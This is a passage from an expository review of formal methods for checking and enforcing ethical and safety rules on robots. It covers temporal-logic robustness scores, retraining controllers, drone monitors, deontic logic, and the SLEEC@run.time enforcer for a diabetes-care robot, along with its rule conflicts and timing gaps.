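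*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines the score step by step. For a condition such as "the gap exceeds the safe distance", the score is the gap minus the safe distance. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window, because the condition must hold throughout, and "eventually" takes the highest, because the condition needs to hold only once.

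Suppose a van cuts in at second 0, and the monitor subtracts the safe distance from the gap once per second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap minus safe distance, in metres | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The score for "always[0, 3] the gap is safe" is −4, and the score for "eventually[0, 3] the gap is safe" is +2. The car therefore met the three-second deadline, exceeding the safe gap by up to two metres, although at its worst it was four metres too close.

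The score can be misleading for rules of the form "when trigger then response". Yamaguchi and colleagues consider a rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a response signal must reach 3 within five time units. If the request peaks at 2, the rule is never triggered and the score is +1, which measures how far the request stayed below the threshold rather than how the response behaved. If the request reaches 4 and the response only 1, the score is −1 even though the response fell short by 2, because the smallest change that would have avoided the violation is lowering the request by 1.

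This is the wrong measure for a normative requirement, since a robot shouldn't score better because its user barely asked for help. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library offers a version that treats the request as fixed. It gives an infinite score in the first case, which indicates that the rule was not tested, and −2 in the second.

This kind of score is also limited because it measures distance, not delay. Many SLEEC rules concern events, such as sounding an alarm within two seconds, and an alarm either sounds or doesn't. Tumova and colleagues mention a separate *temporal robustness*, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. It would distinguish an alarm after 2.1 seconds from one after a minute.

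### Using the scores to retrain a robot

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses robustness scores to improve robots controlled by neural networks. Regulators write the rules in STL and score the robot's recorded runs, and designers use the scores to retrain the controller. The regulators don't need access to the controller. In this study the researchers acted as the regulators, and no public authority took part.

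One robot was a simulated driver in the video game *Mario Kart*. The researchers recorded 100 runs, scored them, changed the rewards used in training, and recorded another 100:

| Rule | Runs that kept it, before and after | Worst score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| stay below the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
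| finish a lap within 1,100 time steps | 86% → 100% | 0 → 1 |

The new rewards penalised speeding and long periods off the track. Because these penalties conflicted with the existing reward for fast laps, the designers also had to weaken that reward. The scores showed which rules needed attention, but a person decided how to change the training.

The worst score matters because, in the second row, 99 of 100 runs followed the rule after retraining, but the remaining run was as bad as the worst one before retraining. All the runs took place on the same empty track, so the improvement might not carry over to another track or to one with traffic. Sanano and colleagues repeated the process with a mobile robot that navigates around obstacles. After retraining, three times as many runs reached the goal in time, and four times as many avoided sharp turns. Obstacle avoidance also improved with a small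 physical robot.

### Drone monitors from aviation safety documents

In aviation, many requirements come from regulations and technical standards. Schirmer's thesis, published by the German Aerospace Center, shows how to get from such documents to monitors for drones. Schirmer arranges what to monitor in a hierarchy and distinguishes temporal, statistical, spatial and parameterised properties. For example, a rule that the drone must stay inside a permitted area is spatial, and a monitor can check it by comparing the drone's position with the area's boundary.

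Engineers often program a robot's task as a *behaviour tree*, which breaks the task into smaller steps. Schirmer adds temporal logic to these trees, so that engineers can add monitoring to an existing program without writing a specification from scratch. After a flight, one algorithm divides the log into segments and matches each to a part of the specification, to show which step went wrong. Another finds the smallest change to the log that would make it satisfy the specification. Schirmer tried both algorithms on automated landings on a ship.

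He also tested monitors during real flights, including one for the boundary of the permitted area. He concludes that they protected the drones effectively, in flight and against errors in machine-learning components. This goes further than the motorway study, which evaluated recordings and left monitoring during the drive to future work.

### One monitor for each rule, or one for all of them

Maierhofer and colleagues report compliance with the rules "individually and together", where "together" means only that a vehicle kept every rule. A joint monitor can't detect more than this on a finished recording, because a vehicle has kept the set of rules exactly when it has kept each one.

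On an unfinished run, a joint monitor can report a failure earlier. In the curtain conflict from the section on 233 rules, `Support` requires the robot to open the curtains by minute 41, but a request at minute 11 makes `Delay` forbid it until after that deadline. The monitors could report:

| | Minute 11 | If the robot opens the curtains at minute 30 | If it keeps them closed |
|---|---|---|---|
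| separate monitors | both rules undecided | `Delay` broken at minute 30 | `Support` broken after minute 41 |
| joint monitor | the set can no longer hold | already reported | already reported |

After each event, the joint monitor checks whether the history has become a situational conflict, which happens at minute 11. The robot can then no longer satisfy both rules, but the warning gives it up to 30 minutes to tell the user, call a carer or let someone decide which rule matters more.

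Joint monitoring requires more computation than separate monitoring because a joint monitor has to solve a satisfiability problem at each event, while a separate monitor only has to track which triggers still need a response. N-Check's test for blocked responses takes so little computation that it could run often, but it would report "transitive" conflicts late.

Even a complete joint monitor wouldn't test realisability. Under the earlier rule that a carer must arrive within 20 minutes, the monitor has to treat the arrival as possible until the deadline passes, even if the carer is stuck in traffic. Adding a forecast of the surroundings, as in *MakSafe*, would allow an earlier warning, but that warning could be wrong.

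Rule writers can also build the foresight into a single rule. The motorway speed rule requires a car to be driving slowly enough to reach an upcoming speed limit without braking abruptly. Suppose a limit of 100 km/h begins 200 metres ahead and the car may brake at no more than 2 m/s². Its speed must then be no more than about 143 km/h, ignoring the time it takes for the braking to build up, so a car at 160 km/h already breaks the rule. Separate monitors for the posted limit and for abrupt braking would detect a violation only when the car braked too hard or entered the new zone too fast. In the published test, however, Maierhofer and colleagues set the maximum speed for braking in time to a fixed 180 km/h, which is too high to prevent a conflict between the posted limit and the ban on abrupt braking.

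### Does a formula about behaviour express a duty?

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) object to expressing duties in ordinary temporal logic. They distinguish four statements: a car will change lanes, it can, it ensures that it does, and it ought to. A formula such as "eventually the car changes lanes" expresses only the first, so it would be true even if the car slid into the next lane on ice.

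Their main argument is that "always" cannot also mean "ought". If "always *p*" is true, then *p* is true now. So if "always" meant "ought", every car that ought to keep its distance would keep it, which is false because agents sometimes violate their duties. It would also be impossible to work out what the car should do after a violation, because "always *p*" and "not *p*" contradict each other, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

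Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use a *deontic* logic, a logic of obligation and permission. This logic, dominance act utilitarianism, assigns a value to each possible future. One action is better than another if it leads to better results whatever the other road users do. An action is optimal if no other action is better, and a car ought to ensure whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. They also wrote a program that checks whether a model of a car has a given obligation, and tried it on a published controller for a self-driving car.

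One analysis applied the logic to *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), rules Intel proposed for how self-driving cars should avoid collisions. Under RSS, a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. The analysis found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, so they need refinement.

Other researchers have expressed RSS in STL. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) formalised the assumptions that must hold for RSS to guarantee safety, so that a monitor can test whether they hold for a real car. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS safe distance to define dangerous situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. The formulas in both papers describe what happens on the road, which doesn't require a logic of duty.

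The same reply applies to monitors in general. A monitor checks its formula against a trace without assuming that the formula is true, so if the car is too close, the monitor returns the verdict "broken" and no contradiction arises. For monitoring, a duty only has to determine which traces violate it.

Temporal logic can even handle one of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's own examples. Someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. A monitor for "eventually, within two days, a visit" gives the same result, because after a first day without a visit, only a visit on the second day can satisfy the formula. Rule writers who anticipate a missed response can also specify what should happen next, as in the "otherwise" clauses of SLEEC rules.

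The objection remains strong where a verdict is used to assign blame. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car may be too close through no fault of its own. MTL has no operator for who caused a situation, so Maierhofer and colleagues had to write an exception for this case. *No More Traffic Tickets*, by Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, claims that an automated vehicle can fully control whether it complies, unless other road users break the rules. Supporting that claim requires a realisability argument about what the car could have done, because the verdict "broken" is the same whether the car caused the violation or could not avoid it.

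## Enforcing ethical rules on a care robot

An enforcer, unlike a monitor, tries to prevent violations. De Sanctis and colleagues proposed SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for SLEEC rules, then built and tested it in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. It guides them through exercises, brings meals that fit their diet, and receives their heart rate, activity and glucose levels from a smartwatch.

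The robot has nine rules. A rule can have a *scope*, a situation such as training time or mealtime, and the enforcer ignores the rule outside that scope. Three rules cover the start of a training session, two cover exercise and two cover meals. The other two apply at any time and cover requests for a patient's data and for food between meals.

### One rule with three exceptions

The researchers' main example is a rule for pauses during exercise. In shortened form it reads:

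```
if not exercising
then ShowNextExercise after 1 minute
unless tooFewRepetitions then Encourage
unless alreadyEncouraged then AskPatient
unless physicalIssue
  then {SuspendSession and AlertNurse}
```

A patient who finishes an exercise rests for a minute and then sees the next one. If the patient stops early, the robot encourages them to continue. If that doesn't help, it asks on its screen what they would like to do, such as take a longer rest. If the patient also has a physical problem caused by the exercises, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

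In the definition of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last exception whose condition holds takes priority. The enforcer interprets the chain differently. It applies an exception only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions hold too. The two readings give these results for a patient who is not exercising:

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical issue | Enforcer's action | Action if the last true exception wins |
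|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | next exercise | next exercise |
| no | no | yes | next exercise | suspend and alert |
| no | yes | no | next exercise | ask the patient |
| no | yes | yes | next exercise | suspend and alert |
| yes | no | no | encourage | encourage |
| yes | no | yes | encourage | suspend and alert |
| yes | yes | no | ask the patient | ask the patient |
| yes | yes | yes | suspend and alert | suspend and alert |

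The readings differ in four of the eight cases. The enforcer's reading works better in the third row, since a patient who finished the exercise after encouragement can go on to the next one. But it is worse whenever the patient has a physical issue. A patient who hurts a shoulder on the last repetition is shown another exercise a minute later, and one who stops early because of the pain is encouraged to continue.

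The researchers deliberately have the robot try encouragement first, so that it can tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control software. This order makes sense if the robot learns about a physical problem only after encouraging the patient, but if it already knows, it has no reason to wait. Stakeholders could avoid the delay by giving physical issues their own rule and adding "and not physicalIssue" to the trigger of the exercise rule.

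The same difference affects the drone's camera rule from the first section. At 40 °C with nobody nearby, Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition requires nothing, but the enforcer would make the drone sound its alarm.

### From a sensor reading to an action

SLEEC@run.time follows a common design for software that supervises other software, called MAPE-K. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge, which here includes the rules. The loop works as follows:

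1. **Monitor.** A program reads the robot's sensors and turns the data into conditions. For example, it compares the repetitions that the camera counted with the number expected.
2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rules once to find out which ones apply.
3. **Plan.** The same run produces a list of required actions, with any delay, deadline or fallback.
4. **Execute.** Another program turns each action into tasks for the robot. The robot's own software carries them out, and they override tasks it had planned earlier.

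The rules take the form of an *abstract state machine*. Its state is a set of tables, and in each step it reads the current values and makes all its changes at once. One table holds the conditions, another the actions the rules require, and a third the time limits. Each step clears the old requirements, evaluates all the rules in parallel and records the new requirements. The rules are separate from the robot's code, so people can replace them without reprogramming the robot.

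The state machine leaves timing to the program that executes its actions. For the exercise rule, it attaches "after 1 minute" to `ShowNextExercise`, and the program does the waiting. "Within ... otherwise" works the same way. If a patient is asleep at mealtime, one rule requires the robot to wake them gently within five minutes, and otherwise to alert a nurse. The state machine outputs the action, the five-minute limit and the fallback, and the program must start a timer and switch to the fallback if time runs out.

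This division leaves some timing questions open. The exercise rule depends on a state, "not exercising", which can last for several minutes. If another condition changes 40 seconds into a rest, the enforcer evaluates the rules again and requires the same action. The paper doesn't specify whether the one-minute wait then restarts. The table of time limits has only one entry per action. If one rule required an alert to the nurse within two minutes and another within five, that entry would need two different values, which counts as an error, even though an alert within two minutes satisfies both rules.

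The published syntax has no ban that lasts for a set period, so it can't directly express the drone's five-minute ban on flying home. The robot can also miss deadlines because it has to reach a stable point in its current activity before it can safely change its behaviour. The researchers don't give a limit on how long that may take.

### The review, the tests and the trial

Four experts reviewed the rules in individual interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. All four were computing researchers, according to the profiles on the project's code and data page, GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems*. The team chose them partly because of earlier collaborations. None was a nurse, doctor or lawyer, so the review provides little evidence about whether the rules would suit a real rehabilitation centre.

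The experts found the rules generally correct and suggested several changes. One expert proposed a rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about why the robot should refuse to share medical data without consent. Two said that refusing respects the patient's autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement, and the team adopted the legal view.

The published version of the first rule still appears to contain a mistake. When a patient is ready to train, the robot greets them and starts the session. If the patient cares about privacy, it also closes the door, and if the room is too warm, it asks for permission to keep the door open instead. But under the last exception, the robot does nothing if it has *not* asked for permission, so it can ask only if it has already asked, and the session never starts. Removing "not" would fix this. The robot would ask once, and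 two other rules would cover the patient's answer.

The researchers simulated the robot's sensors and actions and generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions. The enforcer chose the expected actions in all 750, which is good evidence that the software follows the rules. However, the researchers derived the expected actions from the same interpretation of the rules, so the tests couldn't show that a rule was wrong. A robot that did nothing because of the mistake in the first rule would pass. The researchers also don't report testing whether actions happened on time.

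The robot received its instruction an average of 76 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and at most 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 of the 76 milliseconds. These delays are negligible compared with a two-second deadline, although they don't include the time the robot needs to perform the action. The enforcer ran on a powerful workstation connected over Wi-Fi to a small robot, which ran the test program. The enforcer could be slower on a robot's own computer.

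The researchers also generated 110 artificial sets of 10 to 60 rules and ran 50 tests on each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as AutoCar's, which they counted as 39 rules, so the number of rules is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

In a much smaller trial on a real robot, the researchers ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. Videos and photographs show the robot displaying exercises, asking the user how to proceed and suspending the session. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran or the success rate. The prototype doesn't yet implement time constraints, so the trial doesn't show whether the enforcer can meet a deadline or time the one-minute rest.

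### Working out the current obligations

The enforcer's reading of "unless" comes from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, in which Troquard, De Sanctis and others translate SLEEC rules into classical logic. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't imply that she misses it if she is in Rome, because a speaker can add without contradiction that she might join remotely. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". Adding "in which case C" means "and if B, then C".

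A chain of exceptions becomes a list of separate cases. For the curtain rule from the first section, the cases are:

- If the user asks and is dressed, the robot has to open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it has to leave them closed and explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, it has to open them.

In general, let C₀ be the trigger, O₀ the basic response, and C₁ to Cₙ the conditions of the exceptions with responses O₁ to Oₙ. For each *i* below *n*, the translation contains

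(C₀ and C₁ and ... and Cᵢ and not Cᵢ₊₁) implies Oᵢ,

and it ends with "(C₀ and ... and Cₙ) implies Oₙ". The total length grows with the square of the length of the rule.

Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, notes that researchers group the exceptions in two ways and considers the two computationally equivalent. They may take the same effort to evaluate, but they can require different actions, as the exercise rule shows. The curtain rule, the example in much of this research, doesn't show the difference because its first and last responses are the same, so a dressed and distressed user gets open curtains under either reading.

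*Obligation inference* means working out which obligations follow from the rules and the robot's current observations. If a user who is undressed and calm asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot must leave them closed and explain why, and it has no obligation to open them.

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows is coNP-complete, even if every condition and response is a single statement or its negation. This means no known algorithm is fast for every set of rules. The proof uses the standard hard problem of satisfying many constraints of the form "p or q or r" at once. Each constraint becomes a SLEEC rule, "if not p then r, unless q", which requires nothing if q is true. They also prove that deciding whether an obligation follows is easy if all the conditions are negated statements and all the responses are statements without negation.

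The theorem's difficult cases matter less when the robot knows whether each condition holds and each response is just a list of actions, because a program then only has to go through the rules once. Inference can become hard when the robot doesn't know whether some conditions hold, for example because a sensor has failed.

### Adding inference to NASA's requirements tool

Robots will probably have to work out their obligations on board, with limited computing power. For this reason, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, investigate an efficient method based on Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. Mirani later added SLEEC rules to FRET, the NASA tool whose realisability check found conflicts in the dressing requirements. The user enters a rule, and the extension generates a temporal logic formula and a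 Datalog program. If the robot has to call support when the temperature is above 30 °C, the program contains:

```
callSupport() :- temperature(t), t > 30.
```

This means that the obligation to call support follows if the temperature is *t* and *t* is greater than 30. A second line turns the program into a monitor:

```
violation_of_callSupport() :-
    callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

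The monitoring rule reports a violation if the robot has to call support and no call has been observed, but it does not refer to time. Mirani explains that every obligation takes effect immediately, so a robot with four minutes to call support would violate the rule at once. *Extending FRET with SLEEC Rules*, a paper for the TACAS 2026 conference, also covers inference and monitoring without time windows.

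*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) presents a separate tool that restores the time windows but leaves out inference and monitoring. It translates a rule with *n* exceptions into *n* + 1 FRET requirements, one for each case, and each can have its own timing, such as "within", "after" or "until". The tool can check whether the requirements are realisable and generate test cases from them. Every requirement begins with "whenever", so it applies at every step where its condition holds. If a patient rests for three minutes, a new one-minute delay would therefore start at every step, although the rule's writers probably intended only one.

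| Approach | Works out obligations while the robot runs? | Time windows |
|---|---|---|
| translation to classical logic | yes | none |
| FRET with Datalog | yes, and monitors them | none, obligations are immediate |
| SLEECinFRET | no | many kinds, but no "otherwise" |
| SLEEC@run.time | yes, and enforces them | "after" and "within ... otherwise" in the rules, but not yet on the real robot |

### What enforcement needs from earlier checks

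An enforcer can't satisfy rules that conflict. In a nursing home example from Mirani and colleagues, one rule forbids the robot to open a window when the temperature is below freezing, and another requires it to open the window when a dressed user asks. The rules are consistent, since the robot can follow both if no dressed user asks in freezing weather. But they are not realisable, because a dressed user might ask then, and the enforcer would have to break one of the rules. The researchers fix this by applying the second rule only when it isn't freezing.

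Obligation inference doesn't detect the clash by itself. In the logical translation, "has to open" and "has to leave closed" are separate statements, so a program can derive both. Adding the condition that they exclude each other would make the rules and observations contradictory during operation. In classical logic, every obligation would then follow, including ones unrelated to the window. Someone therefore needs to find such clashes before the robot relies on inference.

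SLEEC@run.time has the same limitation. Its designers list three ways the robot can reach an unacceptable state it can't recover from: it has no rules, its rules are incomplete, or it doesn't carry out its obligations. They leave out conflicting rules because they assume an earlier stage has removed them.

At that stage, they run the state machine with random inputs and check conditions that must always hold, such as never requiring the robot to open and close a door at the same time. This can reveal a conflict but can't prove there is none. The check also depends on someone listing the actions that exclude each other. Suppose a patient with low glucose finishes an exercise and asks for food. One rule makes the robot provide a snack and inform a nurse, while the exercise rule makes it show the next exercise a minute later. The check would accept this unless someone had listed providing a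 snack and showing the next exercise as incompatible.

De Sanctis and colleagues say that other formal methods could find the conflicts instead, as long as they support rules with exceptions. But the checker and the enforcer must interpret the exceptions in the same way. Suppose the stakeholders add a rule that the robot must not show an exercise to a patient with a physical issue. If the last true exception takes precedence, the new rule never conflicts with the exercise rule, which suspends the session whenever the patient has a physical issue. The enforcer, however, would show the next exercise to a patient with a physical issue who had completed all the repetitions, so the two rules would conflict.

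When rules have time windows, the enforcer must choose when to act as well as which action to take. A realisability check can prove that a good strategy exists, but the enforcer still has to follow it. In the dressing example with requests at least 60 minutes apart, if the enforcer left the curtains closed until just before the deadline, a new request could make opening them forbidden.

### Changing the rules while the robot is running

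People can upload a new set of rules to SLEEC@run.time without stopping the robot. This is useful when a patient's needs or the centre's policies change, but a new rule can conflict with the existing ones, even if those were already checked for consistency. For example, a safety officer might add a rule that the robot opens the door whenever the room is too warm. One of the nine rules already requires it to close the door and alert a nurse if the room is too warm and the patient refuses to have the door open. If the patient refused, the robot would have to open and close the door at the same time.

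Removing a rule can also allow a conflict. Suppose the drone has its five-minute ban, its battery rule and a third rule that forbids it to sound the alarm at all. A drone that follows the third rule never starts the ban, so no situational conflict is possible. If the third rule is removed, the other two can conflict again. The drone could still avoid this by staying silent, but an enforcer doesn't necessarily keep it silent.

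De Sanctis and colleagues propose formally analysing revised rules again before uploading them to the robot. Neither of their papers describes an automatic check that would reject conflicting rules during the upload, so the repeat analysis depends on people following the process. SLEECinFRET automatically updates the translated requirements when someone edits a rule, but the paper on it doesn't describe an automatic realisability check after the edit.

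An automatic recheck seems feasible, because *LEGOS-SLEEC* took less than a minute to analyse each of the nine systems in the earlier study, and an upload could be delayed that long. The check should also account for what the robot is doing when the new rules arrive. If a five-minute deadline is already running, someone has to decide whether it still applies, and the papers on SLEEC@run.time don't discuss this.

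### Who decides when rules clash

For most of the care robot's rules, the designers and experts decided in advance which principle takes priority and recorded the drawbacks. For instance, the rule against eating between meals protects the patient's health, but they noted that it restricts the patient's autonomy and imposes on their dignity.

Some rules let the patient decide. When privacy requires a closed door but the room is too warm, the robot is supposed to ask the patient whether it can leave the door open. If the patient agrees, the session starts. If not, the robot closes the door, alerts a nurse and doesn't start the session.

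The published rules set no time limit for the patient's answer. If the software treats a missing answer as "no", the robot could call the nurse as soon as it has asked the question. A deadline, with a fallback if the patient hasn't answered by then, would prevent this.

People can also state their preferences beforehand, so that nobody has to negotiate on the spot. Troquard and colleagues give the example of a service that calls people in order of arrival. Ana has number 3 and has agreed to let blind people go first. Luc, who is blind and has number 5, has agreed to accept such offers. The system therefore calls Luc at turn 3 and thanks Ana. If Luc hadn't opted in, it would have called Ana.

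*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* proposes, as a possible extension, letting the robot and the user negotiate an obligation or how the robot fulfils it. The researchers haven't built this. They also suggest adapting rules to individual users' values, although their paper on the process states that SLEEC rules express socially recognised norms, not individual preferences.

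Negotiation would suit choices that mainly affect the patient, such as taking a longer rest. It would be less suitable for the diet rule, because a patient could talk the robot out of protecting them. One person also cannot waive another's privacy, and nobody can negotiate with an unconscious patient or within the two seconds that a drone has to sound its alarm. The stakeholders would therefore still have to decide which rules a user may change and what the robot should do if it gets no answer in time.
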